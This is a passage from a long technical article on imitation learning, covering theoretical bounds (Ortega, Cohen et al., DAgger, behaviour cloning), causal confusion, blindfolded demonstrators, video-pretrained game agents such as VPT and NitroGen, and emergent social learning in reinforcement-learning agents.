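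Ortega and colleagues credit earlier work with identifying the problem, and the remedy goes back to papers that Ortega wrote with Daniel Braun around 2010. The 2021 paper applied it to language models. In the paper's imagined example, a fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects this to tacos and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers. The model made up its claim about cheeseburgers, so the claim is no evidence of what is on the menu, though it would be good evidence from a person, who would usually have seen the menu. The problem should be small when the conversation already contains the relevant facts.

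Recordings of an expert are not enough to fix this in general. In Ortega and colleagues' training method, the learner acts, and the expert then says what she would have done at the same point. A recording doesn't contain that information once the learner has acted differently from the expert.

Ortega's ideal agent follows the same rule of not learning from its own choices. After each response from the world, it updates the weight of every program by

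new weight ∝ old weight × νₚ(response | history, action)

The formula leaves out the probability that the program assigned to the agent's own action, but it counts a demonstrator's actions as evidence because they are part of the world's response.

### Hiding whose turn it is

The rule prevents self-deception, but it makes another problem worse. Suppose a Portuguese teacher reads out English words. After each word she either says "listen" and gives the translation, or says "your turn" and waits for her pupil. Here are two of the programs that an ideal pupil would consider:

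- The correct translation always comes next.
- The correct translation comes after "listen", and the word "umbrella" comes after "your turn".

Both programs predict everything the teacher says equally well. The pupil's own answers don't count as evidence, so nothing he hears will ever favour the first program over the second. Even the teacher's corrections don help, since both programs can predict those too. If the second program is ten bits longer, it starts with 1/1,024 of the first one's weight and keeps that ratio. If these were the only two programs, the pupil would answer "umbrella" about once every thousand turns for the rest of his life.

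Ortega avoids this by hiding whose turn it is. The teacher reads out a word, and the pupil predicts what comes next before a coin flip decides who speaks, so he has to use the same rule for her turns and his own. A program that predicts "umbrella" on his turns now predicts it on hers as well, and loses its weight as soon as she gives a real translation.

The coin may be biased, and its bias may depend on what has happened so far, but given that history, the result must be independent of what the teacher would say next. The theorem compares the pupil's answer with the *target action*, which is what the teacher would have said. She doesn't have to reveal the target or mark his answers. In a summary for general readers, Ortega compares the arrangement to cooking with a chef who sometimes shows the next step and sometimes leaves it to the learner, without the learner knowing in advance which.

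### How many mistakes?

The theorem measures how far the agent's probabilities M(a) are from the target probabilities μ(a) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ μ(a) · log(μ(a) / M(a))

with natural logarithms. D is zero when the two agree, and large when the agent gives a low probability to something the demonstrator would probably do. The proof has three steps.

The first step uses the inequality M(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x), where x is now everything the world has produced in response to the agent. Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives

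log(μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ −log w(μ) = C

So C limits the agent's total expected divergence in predicting the world, over any length of time.

The demonstrated actions are part of what the world produces. Each part contributes an expected divergence of zero or more to the total, so the demonstrated actions contribute at most C.

The last step carries this limit over to the agent's own turns. At each point where someone has to act, D is already fixed before the coin flip. If the agent acts with probability ρ, that point adds ρD on average to the total for the agent's turns and (1 − ρ)D to the total for the demonstrations. The first is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the second. If these odds never exceed r, then

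expected total divergence on the agent's turns ≤ r × C

When the target is a single correct action, this becomes a limit on mistakes. If the agent gives the correct action probability p, then D = −log p. Its chance of a mistake is 1 − p, which is never greater than −log p. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most rC. For a world whose program is 100 bits long, C is 100 × log 2, or about 69:

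| How often the agent must act | r | Most mistakes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One time in ten | 1/9 | 8 |
| Half the time | 1 | 69 |
| Nine times in ten | 9 | 624 |

The limit rises as the agent takes a larger share of the turns, because the agent then sees fewer demonstrations for each action it has to take. The limit would be the same whether the lessons were a thousand words long or a billion.

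When a demonstrator acts partly at random, the agent can only match the demonstrator's probabilities. The expected number of times it gets the probability of some action, or group of actions, wrong by more than ε is at most rC/(2ε²). If the agent acts half the time, the bound for errors of more than ten percentage points is about 3,500.

The theorem limits the number of mistakes, but not when they happen or how much harm they do. If a situation first arises after 20 years, the agent may make its first mistake about it then.

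A 100-bit program is also very short, about as long as 12 letters of ordinary text. C depends on the length of a program for the agent's whole world, not just for the demonstrator. Suppose, for illustration, that a program for a human teacher and her surroundings were a gigabyte long. If the agent acted half the time, the limit would be about 5.5 billion mistakes. An agent that took one action per second would need about 176 years to make that many, even if every action were a mistake. It might do far better, but the theorem would not guarantee it. Program length also depends on the programming language, so C has no single correct value.

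### Teaching a learning method

Ortega derives a corollary from the theorem: the ideal agent can learn any behaviour a program could carry out. Let f be a rule that takes a prompt and returns an answer. The teacher goes through the possible prompts in an order that keeps returning to each one. After each prompt, a coin flip decides whether she gives the answer, f(prompt), or the agent has to answer. The theorem applies, so the agent makes only finitely many mistakes.

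If there are infinitely many prompts, new ones keep arriving forever. After its last mistake, the agent answers every new prompt correctly the first time. It can't do this by remembering old answers, so it must have found something equivalent to the rule.

The rule f can itself be a method of learning. At the casino, the prompt could list every pull and payout so far on some pair of machines, and f could be the upper confidence bound rule. After finitely many mistakes, an ideal observer would choose as this rule does, even on machines that nobody had demonstrated. It would have learned the player's method as well as what she knew about the machines, provided the record included the payouts.

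Ortega gives more ambitious examples, such as planning the best course of action for a given reward, obeying a set of rules, or repairing a program until it passes a test. He shows that the agent can learn many such rules at once, and the cues for when to use each. An agent can therefore learn reward maximisation from others.

This supports the idea that observation can transmit a learning method. But the ideal observer is a general-purpose learner before it sees any demonstrations, because Solomonoff's method can learn any pattern that a program could produce. The corollary therefore can't show that observation would turn an ordinary neural network into a general-purpose learner. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also contrasts ideal imitators with practical ones.

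### Where the theorem does not apply

No computer can run Ortega's agent, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. No practical method can match the ideal one in every case either. For any predictor that a computer can run, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor and then prints whichever binary digit it did not predict, so the predictor would be wrong every time.

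A computer can learn everything up to some level of complexity. Ortega cites a result by the AI researcher Shane Legg that a predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must have a length at least proportional to n. More general machines would therefore have to be bigger, or keep growing.

The teaching arrangement is artificial too. Ortega's proof requires the coin flip, but real teachers choose when to demonstrate. If a teacher translates the easy words and leaves the hard ones to her pupil, her demonstrations are a poor guide to what he will have to do. Most learners can also tell when it's their turn. A learner driver knows whether he is holding the wheel, so he is in the position of the pupil who hears "your turn". People still learn to drive, presumably because they assume that what is right for the instructor is right for them. Ortega's agent does not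 start with that assumption. Its preference for short programs makes "umbrella" answers rare but can't rule them out.

Ortega says that his theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety. His agent would copy a reckless demonstrator as faithfully as a careful one. Even with a careful demonstrator, the theorem compares each action with what she would do in the agent's current situation. If the agent steers into a field, its next action is compared with how she would drive in a field. The agent could match her perfectly from then on and still end up much worse off than if she had been driving from the start.

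The technical report dates from March 2026, and seems to have drawn no published response so far.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator meant to keep events close to what would have happened with the demonstrator in charge. Earlier theory on imitation mostly assumed that the learner could start again after each attempt. This imitator cannot, but it can ask the demonstrator to take over for a step whenever it is unsure.

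The imitator starts with a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, each with a weight. It updates the weights only when the demonstrator acts, so it never treats its own actions as evidence. Unlike Ortega's agent, it doesn't have to predict the rest of the world. The policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the demonstrator can still be learning.

At each step, the imitator decides what to do as follows:

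1. It ranks the policies by weight. It keeps a policy only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a very small number.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining policies gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. The imitator asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over.

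Suppose two policies remain. One plays the left-hand slot machine 70% of the time and the right-hand one 30%, while the other plays each 50% of the time. The imitator plays left 50% of the time, plays right 30%, and asks the remaining 20%. It asks more often the more the policies disagree, and would never ask if they agreed completely.

Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator chose restaurants for three clients, each of whom would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 possible policies. Over 20 runs of roughly 12,300 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

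They also proved several theorems. One shows that the imitator asks less and less often, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking has a finite expected value. This still allows it to go on asking forever. For example, it could ask with probability 1/√t at step t, which would come to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Another theorem shows that the demonstrator's true policy always remains among those the imitator keeps, with probability at least

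1 − α / w

where w is the true policy's starting weight. As long as it does, the imitator's probabilities converge on the demonstrator's.

Cohen and colleagues' most important theorem for safety is about events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, such as a disaster she would take care to avoid. They prove that such events remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the demonstrator's true policy is among those the imitator keeps and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The imitator doesn't need to know which events are dangerous.

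However, the guaranteed limits are very loose. In the travel agency simulation, α was 10⁻¹⁴, and if every policy started with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But the sum can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps in a run, even if the imitator asks at every step. The guarantee about disasters would be equally uninformative in this example, except for events of extremely low probability. The theorems don't explain why the imitator did well in the simulation.

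Ortega's limit is far lower. It grows with the logarithm of 1/w, so a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gives about 69 mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' limits grow roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, which for the same weight is more than 10¹²⁰. They don't know whether a better proof could reduce this. They suggest that the imitator could start by watching the demonstrator, which would often raise the weight of the true policy quickly. The two results also limit different things, since Ortega's doesn't cover the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

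Cohen and colleagues' imitator has the advantage that a computer could in principle run it, if the list contains only programs that run quickly. But the proofs require the list to include the demonstrator's exact policy. The researchers admit this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the demonstrator. They think a close match might be good enough, but they have not proved it.

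## How well does imitation work in practice, and where does it fail?

Most practical imitators are much simpler than the ideal ones. They train by behavioural cloning on a fixed set of recordings, then act on their own. This can work well, but small mistakes can build up, and the imitator may respond to the wrong features of a situation. The demonstrator may also have known something that the imitator cannot see.

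### How small mistakes build up

A careful driver stays in her lane, so recordings of her driving never show how to get back from the verge. A machine trained only on these recordings has no example to follow if it drifts onto the verge. It may then make a worse mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

Suppose the imitator drives for T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it goes. In the situations that the demonstrator got into, the imitator chooses a wrong action at an average rate of ε per step. While it stays on her path, it can expect at most Tε mistakes, so its chance of ever leaving the path is no more than Tε. Once it leaves, nothing limits how badly it drives, and the trip may cost up to T more than hers. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

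Tε × T = T²ε

If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the imitator has at most a 10% chance of leaving the path, and its expected extra penalty is at most 10. Doubling T raises the limit on the expected extra penalty to 40.

Costs really can grow this fast, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out. Imagine a recruit who marches by checking which foot he moved last and moving the other one. If he slips up, he stays out of step until he happens to slip up again. The formula that Ross and colleagues quote for this kind of case gives the expected number of wrong steps as

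T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε

With the same numbers as before, he can expect about 4.7 wrong steps, or 0.1 if a sergeant corrected him after each one.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to train the imitator in the situations that it gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The demonstrator drives, and the imitator trains on the recordings.
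2. The imitator drives, and the demonstrator says what she would have done in each situation it reached.
3. The imitator trains again on all the data so far, including her new answers.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times, and the designers keep the version that performs best.

An imitator that drifts onto the verge in step 2 now finds out how to get back. Suppose that the final version makes mistakes at rate ε in its own situations, and that one mistake adds at most u to the cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Now start with a trip that she drives alone, and hand it over to the imitator one step at a time. Each step handed over adds at most uε to the expected cost, so the whole trip costs at most

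uTε

more than hers. If u is 1, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If she would need about five steps to undo a mistake, it is 0.5. But if a single mistake can send the car off a cliff, u may be as high as 100, and the limit is 10 again.

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. The full theorem adds a constant to the cost, and a low error rate may be harder to reach in the imitator's situations, which vary more than the demonstrator's. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who will answer questions, including some about situations she would never have got into. Ortega and colleagues needed the same kind of help to stop an imitator from treating its own guesses as evidence. In both cases, the imitator learns from a teacher who responds to what it does, which gives it information it couldn't get by watching.

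### When long tasks are no harder

The T²ε limit assumes a given error rate for the imitator. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how well an imitator can do after a given number of demonstrations, and their results are much more favourable to cloning.

Suppose the imitator chooses among K possible policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and trains on n complete demonstrations. It uses the usual cloning formula. If she always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that the imitator departs from her anywhere in an attempt is at most about

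log K / n

If an attempt can earn at most R in total, an imitator that learns from n demonstrations and has K possible policies to choose from loses at most about R × log K / n. This limit does not depend on the length of the task. A long task gives the imitator more chances to go wrong, but a long demonstration also gives more chances to expose a bad policy during training. With a million possible policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the limit is roughly 1.4% of R, up to a constant factor, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

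The result depends on how the task pays and on whether the imitator uses one policy throughout:

| Reward | Same policy at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most R for the whole task | R log K / n | TR log K / n |
| Up to 1 for each step | T log K / n | T² log K / n |

In the right-hand column, K is the number of policies available at a single step. Task length matters more in this column because each demonstration contains only one example for each step's policy. Neural networks normally use the same weights at every step, so the middle column usually applies. But T² can return if the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step earns a reward, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

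Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, DAgger-style corrections can't improve on cloning. They tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. For a given number of demonstrations, imitators did as well on long versions of the tasks as on short ones, or slightly better. Text-generation experiments gave broadly similar but less clear results.

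The earlier arithmetic still holds, so a policy with an error rate of 0.001 can do as badly as T²ε allows. But Foster and colleagues show that enough demonstrations will usually produce a policy that does better, provided the imitator can match the demonstrator exactly.

### Why steering is harder to copy than chess

An imitator can copy a discrete action, such as a chess move, exactly, but it will always get a continuous one, such as the angle of a steering wheel, slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error of 0.001 that grows by 10% at each step would reach about 14 after 100 steps and 190,000 after 200.

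The result is surprising because it holds even for stable systems, in which the effect of a small push soon dies away. For example, suppose two cars each straighten out by themselves if nobody touches the wheel. Each has a driver whose habits suit that car but would make the other swerve more and more. Recordings of the drivers don't contain enough information for the imitator to tell which car it has. Leaving the wheel alone would be safe, but it would be a poor imitation of either driver. If the imitator matches the recordings with a policy that responds smoothly to the car's position, the policy will make one of the two cars unstable. Tiny errors will then grow into large ones, however the imitator learned from the recordings.

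Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to avoid this problem. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can be more random in some situations than in others. With *action chunking*, the imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them out before it observes again. It can't react to its own errors in the meantime, which gives a stable system time to settle. Ordinary cloning can also work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

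In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, the diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Yet random commands, or no commands at all, eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies. For systems that are unstable to begin with, the researchers prove that no method can rule out exponential growth in error if it learns only from recordings.

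These theorems describe the worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, yet its imitator did no worse on longer walks. Roboticists now commonly use diffusion policies and action chunking, usually because a demonstrator may do the same task in different ways. Simchowitz and colleagues show that these techniques can help even when the demonstrator always does it the same way. Language models avoid this problem because words, like chess moves, are separate options.

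### Copying the brake light

An imitator can do worse when it has more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One imitator trains on pictures of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same pictures with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the one that can't see the light drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and because the light comes on only after the car has started braking, it doesn't brake for pedestrians.

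Training does not correct this, because the light predicts braking very well. Suppose a driver brakes for one stretch of 50 video frames in every 1,000. An imitator that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame will be wrong only when the braking starts and stops, so it predicts 99.8% of the frames correctly. But if it drives the car itself, it will repeat its own previous action and never start braking.

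The problem doesn't require an actual light. Any record of the recent past can give away what the driver was just doing. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in which two imitators learned to drive in a realistic video game, one with access to the car's recent path and one without:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the demonstrator (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
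| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The imitator with the extra information predicted better but drove worse, although the number of collisions varied a lot between runs. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in several simple control tasks and Atari games when they added the demonstrator's previous action to the imitator's input. In Pong, for example, the imitator with this input predicted new demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when it played.

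To find out which features matter, de Haan and colleagues consider every possible set of causes. An input with n features has 2ⁿ such sets, or more than a billion for 30 features. A single network learns a policy for every set by taking as an extra input a list of the features it may use. The researchers then choose between the policies either by asking the demonstrator what she would do in situations where they disagree most, or by running them and comparing the rewards. Both methods gave better results than plain cloning, and the first needed far fewer questions than DAgger. But both require more than recordings, since the wrong explanation fits the recordings as well as the right one.

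Causal confusion makes it harder to learn how someone else learns. To copy the scoring rule of the woman at the slot machines, an imitator has to see her earlier pulls and payouts. But once she has nearly made up her mind, she mostly repeats her last pull. The imitator can then predict her well by assuming she will repeat it, without using the payouts. Hiding her earlier pulls and payouts would prevent this shortcut, but it would also hide the evidence she learns from.

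### Demonstrators who know more than the imitator

In the brake-light example, the imitator could see the pedestrian. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) discusses the case where the imitator can't see the hazard. The hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, so the light and her later braking are correlated for a reason the imitator can't observe.

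Suppose a police officer is directing traffic with hand signals that a self-driving car can't recognise. In the car's recordings, a driver at the same junction sometimes goes and sometimes waits, for no reason the car can detect. If she goes 70% of the time, a car trained by cloning her behaviour will also go 70% of the time, whatever the officer is signalling. A million more recordings would only make the car's estimate of that 70% more precise.

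Differences between the learner's body and the demonstrator's cause similar trouble. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, note that a humanoid robot can't move exactly as a person does, and that a robot without a sense of touch may be unable to push a peg into a hole as deftly as its demonstrator. They prove that a learner can still get close to the best policy available to it, but their guarantee includes a penalty for the difference between that policy and the demonstrator's, and more data can't remove that penalty.

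Such a learner is bound to make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it has to practise to discover which ones are serious. Earlier methods had the learner start its practice from situations in the expert's demonstrations. This is wasteful if the learner can't reach those situations on its own, as when a robot can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get that far. Expert demonstrations may therefore be a poor guide for a learner that can't do what the expert does. In the researchers' simulated control tasks, learning went better when practice also started from situations in other recordings, such as those of less skilled behaviour.

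### Blindfolding the demonstrator

Designers can also hide information from a demonstrator who knows too much. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people demonstrate tasks with part of their view covered, then trained imitators on the full images.

One task was a video game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. People who could see the whole maze went almost straight to the cheese, in 29 steps on average. People who could see only the mouse's immediate surroundings had to search, and took 52. Zisselman and colleagues trained one imitator on each group, with 2,000 demonstrations from the same 100 mazes, then tested both in new mazes. They report these scores, out of a possible 10:

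| Training data | Steps in the data | Score in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 demonstrations with a full view | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| 4,608 demonstrations with a full view | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| 2,000 demonstrations with a blindfold | 103,238 | 6.37 |

Blindfolded demonstrations were longer and so contained more data, but this does not explain the difference, because using twice as many steps from ordinary demonstrations hardly helped (middle row). Both kinds of imitator did well on mazes they had trained on. The advantage of blindfolded demonstrations in new mazes also appeared in a harder game with locked doors and keys.

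A likely explanation is that a direct route is useful only in one maze. An imitator of the sighted players has seen few examples of turning back to draw on when it takes a wrong turn in a new maze. The blindfolded players constantly hit dead ends, so their recordings show how to get out of them.

The researchers then moved to a real robot arm, which had to insert pegs of different shapes into matching holes. People controlled it through cameras on its wrist, and gave 400 demonstrations for each training shape. For the blindfolded group, software covered the hole in the live video, so they had to turn the peg and try again until it went in. In one set of comparisons, the robot trained on only a square and a star. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the picture as a cruder blindfold:

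| Demonstrators' view | Demonstrators' success | Square | Star | Plus sign (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole covered | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

With the hole covered, demonstrations of two shapes were enough for the robot to insert two new ones almost every time. Moderate noise also worked well, but heavy noise made the demonstrators fail too often to be worth copying. The robot did better even on the training shapes, presumably because it had learned to recover from small errors in its movements.

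Zisselman and colleagues support these results with a theorem. Part of an imitator's error on new tasks is at most proportional to

√(I / m)

where m is the number of demonstrated tasks, and I measures how much information about the particular task goes into the demonstrator's choices. Halving this limit takes four times as many tasks, or a blindfold that cuts I to a quarter. The theorem also counts the demonstrator's own mistakes, which is why a blindfold can be too thick. It assumes a limited set of possible actions, so it fits the mazes better than the continuous movements of the robot arm.

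In the peg experiment, the researchers used equal numbers of demonstrations but did not report a comparison with equal numbers of steps, so longer recordings may explain part of the robot's improvement. Each task also needs its own blindfold, and the researchers have no general way to choose a good one.

Still, this is the clearest case so far of imitators picking up part of a method. A blindfolded demonstrator, like the woman still finding out which slot machine pays, shows how to deal with not knowing. The imitators' networks also had a memory, so they could take account of what they had already tried. But the method only covers a narrow range of problems, and knowing how to adjust a peg until it fits doesn't help a robot tie a knot.

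### Has the imitator learned the task?

Researchers often test imitators in situations so close to the demonstrations that they can succeed from memory, without understanding the task. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, showed this for two popular tests. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. They recorded the actions from one successful attempt, which scored −106.5, and replayed them unchanged in 100 new attempts. The replays averaged −104.9, and anything above −110 counts as solving the task. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, they looked up the most similar recorded situation at each step and repeated the expert's action. This scored 3,530, compared with the expert's 3,536.

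Gavenski and Rodrigues built a test that uses separate sets of mazes for training and testing. Each maze is a five-by-five grid, and the imitator can see all of it. A standard search procedure can solve any such maze, so an imitator that had learned how to find a route would solve the new mazes as well as the old ones.

Imitators trained by six methods on the shortest routes through 100 mazes solved between 4% and 75% of those mazes, but no more than 5% of new ones. The start and the goal were always in the same two corners, which should have made the new mazes easier. DAgger solved 57% of the training mazes and 4% of the new ones, so even a demonstrator's corrections did not teach it to find routes.

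The six methods did poorly partly because their networks were weak and their training was short. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained a cloned policy ten times as long, it solved all the old mazes and 34% of the new ones. With a larger network as well, it solved 53% of the new ones. But the gap between 100% on old mazes and 53% on new ones suggests that the larger network still had not learned a general way of finding routes. The researchers think it had learned to recognise useful patterns in the walls.

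This test could be repeated with a blindfolded demonstrator. Gavenski and Rodrigues demonstrated only shortest routes, and such demonstrations worked badly for Zisselman and colleagues. An imitator might learn more from someone who explores the maze and backs out of dead ends. The two sets of results don't settle this, because the mazes, networks and amounts of data all differed.

### Learning from 70,000 hours of Minecraft

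A hundred mazes is very little experience, whereas people have uploaded an enormous number of videos of themselves doing things. Most of these videos lack a record of the actions taken. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company OpenAI filled in the missing actions for videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings.

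The team paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train the model that fills in the missing actions, called an *inverse dynamics model*. It uses frames from both before and after an action, which makes identifying the action much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If a menu opens in the next frame, for example, the player has probably just pressed the key that opens it. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings that it hadn't trained on. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of recorded play would have been enough.

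The team then used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second model on the labeled video by ordinary cloning. The second model had to choose each action using only what came before it.

The second model learned to swim, hunt animals, chop down trees and turn the wood into planks. It sometimes made a crafting table, which takes a good player about 50 seconds and nearly 1,000 actions. But it averaged only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further training on recordings of people building a simple house greatly increased that rate and led the model to make stone tools.

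To go further, it needed reinforcement learning. The team gave a version of the model ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world, and rewarded it for each item it obtained along the way. After more than 20 years' worth of simulated play, this was how it compared with people who had the same goal:

| Obtained within ten minutes | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
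| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

A model that started reinforcement learning without having seen any videos never learned to collect logs reliably. To get one log, a player has to hit a tree for 60 steps in a row, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The video-trained model already knew how to do this, so it could earn its first rewards and improve from there. It also needed a penalty for drifting too far from what it had learned from the videos. Without the penalty, it forgot skills it would need later while practising the earlier ones.

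These experiments always placed the model in new Minecraft worlds, never in a different game. People in the videos also chopped trees and smelted iron, so the model was performing variations on behaviour it had seen. The experiments showed that an imitator could learn from video without recorded actions and acquire skills it would hardly ever discover through practice alone. They did not test whether the model could learn a new game.

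### More than 1,000 games

A more recent project comes closer to such a test. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chip company NVIDIA and several universities that learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. Some players add a picture of a game controller to their videos, with buttons that light up when pressed. The researchers trained a network to read the players' actions from these pictures, so they didn't need an inverse dynamics model. The network got the state of the buttons right in 96% of frames.

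Like the brake light, the picture of the controller could have misled the model. The model could have learned to predict a player's actions by reading them off the picture, and would then have failed in a game without it. The team therefore covered the picture before training. They also discarded stretches in which players did little, because the model had become too likely to do nothing. During play, the model uses a single frame to choose its next 16 actions together, with a technique closely related to diffusion.

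The team tested it on 30 tasks, such as beating an enemy or reaching a certain place, in 10 commercial games. It completed a useful share of them with no training on those games beyond the original videos. It did about as well in worlds generated afresh each time as in fixed worlds it could have memorised, so it had learned more than particular sequences of moves.

For a harder test, the researchers left one game out of the training videos, then trained the model further on a limited number of recordings of that game. They compared it with an identical network that had seen only those recordings. They did this for two games, and the advantage of having watched the other games varied a lot:

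| Game left out | What they measured | Relative improvement in success |
|---|---|---|
| Game seen from above, with changing levels | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| 3D action game, 30 hours of recordings | Combat | 52% |
| 3D action game, 30 hours of recordings | Finding the way | 25% |
| 3D action game, 30 hours of recordings | Tasks peculiar to the game | 5% |

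These improvements are relative, so a gain of 52% could mean that success rose from 20% to about 30%, or from 50% to 76%.

The model gained most on tasks that resemble those in other games. Dodging and attacking work similarly in many action games, so a model that has watched hundreds of them has a head start. The model gained very little on tasks that depend on rules specific to one game, which a player has to discover. If watching 1,000 games had taught the model how to learn games in general, it should have learned these rules faster too. A 5% gain is weak evidence of such general learning, and the test covered only one game.

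The model's design also limits what it could have learned. It chooses each action from a single frame, so it can't remember which attack failed a minute ago. The researchers tried giving it more past frames and found no benefit, perhaps because the current frame usually shows what to do next in a fast action game. But without memory, the model can't get better at a game while it plays, as a person does in the first hour. It can improve only when someone collects more recordings and trains it again.

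## Can agents be trained to learn from others?

Unlike the video-game imitators, a new employee can watch a colleague operate a machine for ten minutes and then take over. An agent with fixed weights could do the same if its policy covered whom to watch, what to remember and when to act on it. In several experiments, agents learned such a policy through ordinary reinforcement learning, without being programmed with it or rewarded for copying, because paying attention to others helped them earn their own rewards.

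### Following someone who knows the way

Borsa and colleagues put a learner and a teacher in a simulated building with two rooms. In each attempt the goal was in one of eight corners, and the teacher knew which one and went straight there. The learner got a reward only when it reached the goal. When it could see the whole building, including the goal, it ended up performing equally well with or without the teacher, but when the goal was invisible, it did better with the teacher. In a harder version, where the learner could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to find the teacher, stay close and follow it to the goal. It could then do this in a building with nine rooms, without further training.

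But it had learned very little about the building. When the researchers removed the teacher, the learner waited in the first room unless it could see a goal from there. They solved this by hiding the teacher more and more often during training, until the learner could manage alone.

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used experts that had no extra information. Their agents had to visit three identical-looking goals repeatedly, in an order that changed with each attempt. They earned 1 point for the first goal and every correct one after it, and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. An agent that picks between the other two goals at random therefore loses a quarter of a point per visit on average. Every agent that trained alone learned to stop after the first goal. The experts had trained with a penalty that started low and gradually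 rose, and had learned to work out the order with few mistakes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning agents did no better with these experts around. The method that Ndousse and colleagues used changes a network's weights in the direction

Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ

where Rₜ is the total reward that follows action aₜ. Suppose an agent watches an expert open a door with a key, but earns nothing itself during that attempt. Every Rₜ is zero, so the whole sum is zero and the agent learns nothing from what it saw.

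The researchers' remedy was to train the network to predict what it would see next as well. This adds an error to minimise:

(1/T) Σ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

where ŝₜ₊₁ is the prediction and T is the number of steps. Now the opening door produces an error even without a reward, and the network can reduce it only by taking account of what the expert does. The agent is still free to ignore the expert if following it doesn't pay.

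With this addition, most training runs produced agents that scored higher than the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the goals and incurred the penalties, then followed it once it had found the correct order. They also did better than conventional imitators in new mazes with new experts. Like Borsa's learner, they came to depend on having another agent present. But when the researchers continued one agent's training with experts absent from three quarters of its attempts, it could still learn from experts and did better alone than agents that had never encountered one.

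### When there is nothing to gain from watching

Borsa's learner ignored the teacher when it could see everything for itself. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* gives a general argument for why this happens. The argument applies to agents that are *fully observed*, meaning they can see everything that affects their rewards, and *tabular*, meaning they keep a separate estimate for every action in every situation.

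Let x be the state of the world, e what the expert is doing, and Q the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. If the expert affects neither the agent's rewards nor the results of its actions, then

Q(x, e, a) = Q(x, a)

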